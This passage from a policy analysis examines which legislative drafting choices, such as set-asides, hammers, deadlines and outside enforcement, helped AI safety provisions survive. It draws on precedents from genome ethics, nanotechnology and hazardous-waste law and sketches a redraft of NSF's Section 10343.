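| Federal AI testing centre | Institution | At most $10 million in 2026 | None | Nothing | Executive branch | No statute / yes / partly / narrowed |
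| Company reporting, Order 14110 | Duty on companies | None dedicated | 90 days | Nothing | Commerce Department | No / no / briefly / lost |
| Safeguards for agencies' AI | Instruction | Agencies' budgets | April 2026 | Agency stops using the system or gets a waiver | Agencies themselves | Yes / shared / partly / narrowed |
| DNA screening | Condition on grants | None dedicated | August 2025, for the revision | Nothing | Funding agencies | Uncertain / no / partly / mostly kept |
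| Data-centre security, Order 14141 | Condition on leases | Developers | Before each lease | No lease | Defense and Energy Departments | No / no / never / lost |
| EU duties on listed high-risk uses | Duty on companies | National budgets | August 2026, now December 2027 | Duty starts anyway | National authorities | No / uneven / not yet / narrowed |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Duty on companies | AI Office budget | August 2025 | Duty starts anyway | AI Office | Yes / shared / partly / kept |
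| California duties on developers | Duty on companies | State budget | January 2026 | Duty starts anyway | Attorney general | Yes / requested / partly / kept |
| CalCompute | Institution | Needs a separate appropriation | January 2027 | Nothing | State agency | No / no / no / kept on paper |
| Texas bans | Duty on companies | State budget | January 2026 | Duty starts anyway | Attorney general | Yes / shared / too early / kept |
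| Colorado high-risk duties | Duty on companies | State budget | February 2026 | Duty starts anyway | Attorney general | No / shared / never / largely lost |
| New York duties on developers | Duty on companies | Fees on developers | January 2027 | Duty starts anyway | New state office | Not yet / yes / not yet / narrowed |

The provisions that did best usually combined several favourable drafting choices, so it is hard to credit any single choice. Some choices have no good example among the AI cases, but older laws on genetics, nanotechnology and hazardous waste provide some of the missing examples.

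### Money in the law or a fixed share

Congress can protect a safety provision's funding in the yearly budget process either by appropriating the money in the same law, as it did for the CHIPS guardrails, or by creating a set-aside, which reserves a fixed share of a budget for one purpose. None of the AI provisions has a permanent set-aside. The closest is the minimum funding level for NIST's AI work, which covers only 2026.

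The best-known precedent is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA. James Watson, who led the American side, announced at a press conference that he would spend 3 to 5 percent of the budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). Congress later wrote a minimum share into law in *42 USC 285s*, which requires the director of the genome institute to make "not less than 5 percent" available for this work.

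The programme has run since 1990. Its set-aside was $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), which describes it as 5 percent of what the institute spends on outside research. This amount is more than NSF spent on its only announced round of ReDDDoT grants, and the genome institute must set the money aside every year. If Congress cuts the institute's budget by a tenth, funding for ethics research falls by about a tenth, but the director cannot take the whole cut from ethics research.

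The law allows one exception to the 5 percent rule, which lapses for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the requirements. This seems a sensible way to avoid paying for bad research, and the certification makes the decision visible.

The programme's influence on policy has been much less secure than its funding. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program: A Missed Opportunity?* (Hanna, 1995) opens with a warning from Thomas Murray, a member of the programme's working group, that ELSI is "not a guarantee that all is well in the Genome Project". Murray pointed out that the group was neither a commission nor a regulator and had no power to control anything in the public interest. The set-aside paid for scholarship, but nobody had a duty to act on the results. The researchers also depended on grants from the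 institute whose field they were studying.

Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 to promote nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. It told agencies to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns alongside the technology itself, but did not reserve a share of funding for those concerns, so agencies chose the amount. For fiscal year 2006 they reported $37.7 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks, about 3 percent of federal nanotechnology research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects behind that figure were not mainly about such risks.

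Nanotechnology is therefore a mixed counterexample. Agencies spent a meaningful amount on safety without a set-aside, and their reported share matched the 3 percent of its genome budget that the Energy Department had to spend on ethics. But about a fifth of the reported money was mislabelled. A set-aside would not have prevented this, and might have made it worse by giving agencies a target to reach.

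A fixed share can also be too much in a quiet year and too little when a new danger appears, and every programme with a guaranteed share leaves less for other programmes. Appropriating money in advance protects only the spending, not the conditions on it. Intel still received most of its CHIPS money after the government dropped the project milestones attached to it.

### Conditions on subsidies

A company that wants a subsidy has to sign an agreement before it receives anything, so officials do not need to find and inspect every firm in the industry. Chip companies also had a reason to want the Commerce Department to finish its rule on expansion in China. Without the rule, the department could not easily have signed agreements, and the companies would have gone unpaid.

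How well a clawback deters companies depends on how likely they think it is to be enforced. Suppose a company has received $2 billion and would earn an extra $200 million from a forbidden expansion. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the government will discover the expansion and recover the money, its expected loss is $1 billion, so it should obey. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is $100 million, so the expansion is worth the risk. A mandatory clawback, such as the one in the CHIPS expansion limit, makes recovery more likely, while official discretion or secret renegotiation makes it less likely.

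NSF's research-security rules also worked well as conditions, because universities need the grants and already have offices that check compliance. The data-centre terms in Order 14141 did not, because no company had accepted them by signing a lease before President Trump revoked the order. A late revision to the DNA-screening condition has left researchers unsure which rules will apply.

A funding condition binds only those who want the money, and rich companies can most easily do without it. The amount matters too, since California could easily have refused the broadband money that Senator Cruz proposed in 2025.

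### Duties placed directly on companies

A direct duty can start without any further decision by an agency. California's SB 53 is the clearest example because it also contained a provision that depended on a later decision. Its duties on developers started on schedule, while CalCompute still lacks the appropriation it needs. The EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models also began on time, even though the code of practice was late.

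Colorado also placed duties directly on companies, but those duties never took effect. The EU's high-risk duties did not take effect on their original date either. Both sets of duties covered far more organizations than California's duties or the EU's general-purpose duties did. A direct duty seems more likely to last when few companies have to change much, but that also means it achieves less.

A legislature that wants a duty to work without an agency rule must also describe the duty precisely or let companies fill in the details. SB 53 mostly lets companies fill them in, so OpenAI could answer an alleged violation with its own reading of its own framework. The EU instead left the details to standards bodies, so its duties depended on another body's timetable, as they would with an agency rule.

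### Deadlines without a penalty

Congress often sets a deadline for an agency to act but provides no consequence for missing it. Gersen and O'Connell, in *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008), used data on federal rulemaking to show that deadlines generally make agencies faster, but only modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) puts their estimate at about 100 days on average, for a process that typically takes 511 days. Agencies met the deadline in only 27 percent of cases. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) cites the 2008 study's figures for average lateness, which were 386 days overall and 508 days for significant rules.

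These numbers are compatible. If Congress sets a deadline 15 months before an agency would otherwise finish a rule, the agency can finish three months sooner and still be a year late. Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which probably take longer, so simply comparing rules with and without deadlines might understate how much deadlines speed up rulemaking.

Atherley (2015) found a better record in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute. He collected more than 4,320 deadlines from 1995 to 2014, dropped those with missing details, and estimated that agencies met about half of the rest. He counted temporary rules as compliance and relied on dates that agencies reported themselves. Even with this more generous method, he found more than 1,400 missed deadlines.

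A deadline may matter more for whether an agency acts at all. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, traced 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department power to make rules. Only 41 percent led to any final rule. The share was 63 percent where Congress used mandatory words such as "shall issue", and 36 percent where it permitted a rule. In one of their statistical models, a deadline raised the predicted chance of a rule from 39 to 60 percent.

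The deadline result is tentative because only 27 of the laws contained a deadline, and the effect reached statistical significance only at the 10 percent level, in two of the three main models. The data also end in 1990 and cover only the Interior Department. Still, the finding on mandatory language was consistent across all the models. Even when Congress ordered a rule, the department failed to produce one more than a third of the time, which suggests that NSF's neglect of Section 10343 was not unusual.

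A deadline can be less effective when an agency has too many others to meet. Wu notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, required more than 400 rules within a year, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat compliance as a management problem in which officials weigh what is politically feasible against what their staff can handle. On this view, an agency with ten overdue duties will start with those that someone powerful is asking about.

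### Deadlines with an automatic default

An automatic default writes into the law what happens if the agency does nothing, so the agency must choose between acting and accepting that outcome. American lawyers call this a "hammer". The best-known examples are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards for hazardous waste before companies could bury it. If EPA missed its deadlines, the law would in most cases ban land disposal of the waste altogether.

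This led industry to support timely rules. A chemical company might dislike an expensive treatment standard, but without one it might have nowhere to put its waste. The hammers were deliberately harsh, since a mild default would have worried nobody. Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of the programme, called them "draconian" compared with the agency's normal requirements and counted 72 deadlines in the amendments, 58 of them within two and a half years.

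EPA largely kept to the timetable for wastes it already regulated. According to Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the agency divided most of them into three groups and issued rules in August 1988, in June 1989 and on 8 May 1990, the last day allowed.

The same law gave EPA six months to set standards for any waste it listed later, but did not automatically ban the waste if EPA missed the deadline. EPA missed these deadlines, according to its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and EPA agreed to a court-approved schedule and issued the remaining rules in four phases between 1991 and 1998.

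This is unusually good evidence for hammers, because the agency, the statute and the type of work were the same. But some of the difference probably came from the length of the deadlines, since six months is far too short for most rules, while EPA had up to five and a half years for the older wastes.

The hammer also made one of the rules worse. In its proposed rule for the last group, EPA had discouraged companies from diluting many dangerous wastes, since dilution can leave toxic substances in place. The final rule allowed dilution for most wastes that were hazardous because they were ignitable, corrosive or reactive. Needleman says EPA left the toxic substances unaddressed because it was short of time and under pressure from the hammers. In 1992 a federal appeals court overturned parts of the rule, partly because EPA had admitted the problem but not solved it.

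Similarly, under a 1990 law, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed food labelling rules would become final if the agency did not finish them within 24 months. A case study described by the Congressional Research Service found that the agency largely met the deadline, a considerable achievement given its usual record, but neglected other duties and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

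The EU AI Act had something close to a hammer, since its high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 with or without standards. Legislators postponed the duties six days before they were due to start. The waste law may have differed because a finished EPA rule gave industry immediate relief, which made lobbying the agency worthwhile. European companies could not count on the standards committees to finish, and asking legislators for a delay was easier. A default that affects thousands of firms will survive only if the legislature is willing to let it take effect.

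Defaults can also favour the people a safety provision is meant to restrain. The proposed FRONTIER Act would override state rules on incident reports even if the Commerce Department never put most of the federal rules into effect. If each state rule ended only when its federal replacement began, companies would have a reason to want the department to put the federal rules into effect.

### A statute instead of an executive order

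President Trump ended the company reporting required by Executive Order 14110 when he revoked the order on his first day back in office. He also called for an end to the CHIPS Act, but Congress kept it, and its guardrails stayed in force. A statute can also support measures that began in an executive order, as one did for agencies' inventories of their AI uses.

A statute protects a provision mainly against repeal. That did little for Section 10343, because NSF could ignore it without anyone repealing it. Colorado's legislature replaced its own statute before the law took effect. The federal testing centre has lasted three years under two presidents without a statute, though with a narrower purpose and a less certain future.

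Statutes are also slow to pass, and negotiators can remove much of their content. Federal agencies reportedly completed every task that Executive Order 14110 set for its first 90 days, before most bills would have had a hearing. For an urgent danger, an order followed by a statute may work better than waiting for Congress. But the order may make a statute seem less urgent, and Congress may then never write one.

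### Enforcement from outside the agency

If only the responsible agency can enforce a provision, nobody else can step in when the agency neglects it. A law can instead let affected people sue, require an inspector general or auditor to report, or share enforcement with state officials. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of deadlines set by courts, compared with about half of those set by Congress. Judges often set a date after hearing how much progress the agency has made, which may explain part of the gap. But when a judge sets the deadline, someone is also watching whether the agency meets it.

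US law already allows some suits of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can compel an agency to take a specific action if a statute requires it, which usually means that Congress wrote "shall" rather than "may". Federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must do when an agency misses a deadline set by statute. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, has held that the judge must order the agency to act, while the District of Columbia Circuit weighs the delay against the agency's other priorities.

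In one such case, the Food and Drug Administration admitted repeatedly missing a 180-day limit for deciding on generic drugs. The District of Columbia court still refused to intervene, because the agency was behind on all the applications and an order would have moved one company to the front of the queue without adding reviewers.

Section 10343 would be a fairly good candidate for a court order, because under it the director "shall revise proposal instructions" by a certain date. But it would be hard to find a plaintiff whom the delay has harmed. Even a successful plaintiff might gain little, because a court can order an agency to write a rule but can't dictate what the rule contains, so NSF could comply with one vague paragraph.

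Most of the AI laws offer less than this. In California and Texas, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the main duties, and Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights. Congress largely shielded the CHIPS expansion limit from lawsuits, including any by chip companies. The main drawback of outside enforcement is that opponents can use it too. For example, industry groups and environmental groups both challenged EPA's 1990 waste rule.

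Wu suggests that Congress could offer an agency lighter judicial review if it meets its deadline, so that officials who work quickly spend less time in court. Wu thinks this suits agencies that lack resources but share Congress's aims, and that penalties work better against an agency that is avoiding its duty. NSF may have been closer to the first kind in 2024, but by 2026 it looked more like an agency avoiding its duty.

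### Section 10343 rewritten

The original section gave NSF a deadline but no incentive to meet it. The following illustrative version, which is not before Congress, adds a set-aside and an automatic default.

> (a) Within 24 months of enactment, the Director shall revise the proposal instructions to require in every full proposal a statement of no more than one page. The statement shall describe any readily foreseeable risk that the research could cause significant harm to society, and any steps to reduce that risk, or explain why no such risk is apparent.
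>
> (b) If the revised instructions have not taken effect by that date, the Director may not fund a full proposal submitted afterwards unless it includes the statement described in subsection (a). This restriction ends when the revised instructions take effect.
>
> (c) In each fiscal year, the Director shall spend at least 0.5 percent of the Foundation's appropriation on research into the ethical and societal implications of the work it supports.
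>
> (d) The Inspector General shall publish a yearly report on compliance, listing the projects counted under subsection (c).

The new text drops two qualifiers from the U.S. Code, "where such considerations are applicable" and "as deemed necessary by the Director". It still lets applicants report no apparent risk, as most mathematicians and many others reasonably would.

If this had been the law in 2022, NSF could still have missed the deadline, but applicants would have had to write the statement from August 2024. University grant offices would have added it to their checklists, because they would lose the award without it, and would probably have pressed NSF for guidance. The set-aside would have come to about $44 million in 2026, more than twice the ReDDDoT round. Congress would have had less reason to suspend this default than one that stopped all grants, because a missing rule would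 only have required each applicant to write a page.

An agency that disliked the section could still get around most of it:

- It could publish instructions on time that define "readily foreseeable" so narrowly that almost nobody has a risk to describe. The default would then never apply.
- It could fold the page into the Broader Impacts section. In 2010, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts, Congress redefined that criterion around goals such as economic competitiveness and national defence, so a short passage on harm could easily get lost there.
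- It could tell reviewers to check only that the page exists. If 43,000 applicants pasted in the same paragraph, every one of them would comply.
- It could relabel existing projects to reach 0.5 percent, as agencies did to some extent with nanotechnology.

The Inspector General's list would expose some of the relabelling, and an outside panel could approve the guidance, but Congress cannot easily make reviewers take the page in each proposal seriously. Congress could also undo the section with one line in a spending law forbidding NSF to spend money enforcing it. The redraft would probably have secured a page in every proposal and a steady research budget, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented any harm.

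### Whether strong wording only reflects strong support

Political support, rather than drafting, may have protected these provisions. Legislators write strong provisions when they care about the subject, and they might have defended those provisions whatever the wording. Congress gave the CHIPS guardrails money and a mandatory clawback because members of both parties worried about China, and the same worry might have protected a weaker clause. If so, political support explains both the strong wording and the provisions' survival, and changing the wording alone would not protect a provision.

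MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, studied laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those periods, and deadlines speed them up further. Some of the apparent effect of a deadline must therefore come from unified party control. Section 10343 is consistent with this, since the Democrats who passed it lost the House about 19 months before its deadline.

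The 1984 waste amendments also had unusual backing. Ottinger, in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, calls passing such strong amendments "a remarkable feat". A Congress less interested in hazardous waste would probably not have threatened to ban its disposal. But the amendments passed under a Republican president, a Republican Senate and a Democratic House, so strong wording does not require one party to control the presidency and both chambers.

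Comparing clauses within a single law helps separate the effect of drafting from the effect of legislators' support, because the same legislators voted for both clauses. EPA met its timetable for old wastes but missed it for new ones. California's duties on developers started, but CalCompute did not. These comparisons are not conclusive, because legislators may have cared more about one clause and therefore written it more carefully. Still, the California case suggests that drafting mattered. Senator Wiener had put CalCompute in two successive bills, and it had drawn far less opposition than the duties on developers, but it stalled because its section required an appropriation.

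MacDonald and McGrath's theory also implies that wording matters. In their account, a majority that expects to lose power sets deadlines so that its rules are finished before then, which would be pointless if drafting had no effect of its own. A coalition that is strong in 2022 can protect a provision in 2026, when some of its members have lost their seats or lost interest, by writing funding or a default into the law.

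Wording seems to matter most for provisions with moderate support. A determined majority can remove almost any clause, as happened in Colorado and the EU, and a popular security rule may survive without careful wording. Section 10343 and CalCompute had moderate support and few active opponents, but they could fail without anyone powerful acting against them.

### Rules that age badly

Provisions drafted to withstand a hostile successor are also harder for a sensible one to update. AI changes quickly, so a legislature that fixes thresholds, budget shares and dates may bind successors who know much more. As computing gets cheaper, for example, less remarkable models will gradually cross the EU's threshold for the most capable ones. A required page on foreseeable risks could become a formality once every applicant has an AI system that can write it in seconds.

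A default can also force an agency to settle a question before anyone understands it, as with EPA's dilution rule. The same could happen with AI, because the science of testing AI models is probably less settled than the chemistry of industrial waste was in 1990.

One reply is to require an agency to act but let it decide the substance. The 1984 amendments fixed the dates but let EPA choose the treatment standards. They also allowed a company to bury untreated waste if it could show that the waste would not migrate for as long as it remained hazardous. That exception adapts to new technology and puts the burden of proof on the company. The EU AI Act similarly requires the Commission to adjust the Act's computing threshold when necessary.

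However, an official who can update a threshold can also raise it until the provision covers nobody. The FRONTIER Act's threshold could move only upwards. A safer rule would allow changes in both directions, require officials to publish their reasons, and keep the old threshold in force until a new one is ready.

Expiry dates also force legislators to reconsider a provision. They suit experiments such as Utah's sandbox, but they make a safety duty easier to lose. A statute normally stays in force until legislators repeal it, whereas a duty with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a second vote. A compulsory review would reveal outdated rules with less risk, provided the duty stayed in force while the legislature decided what to do.
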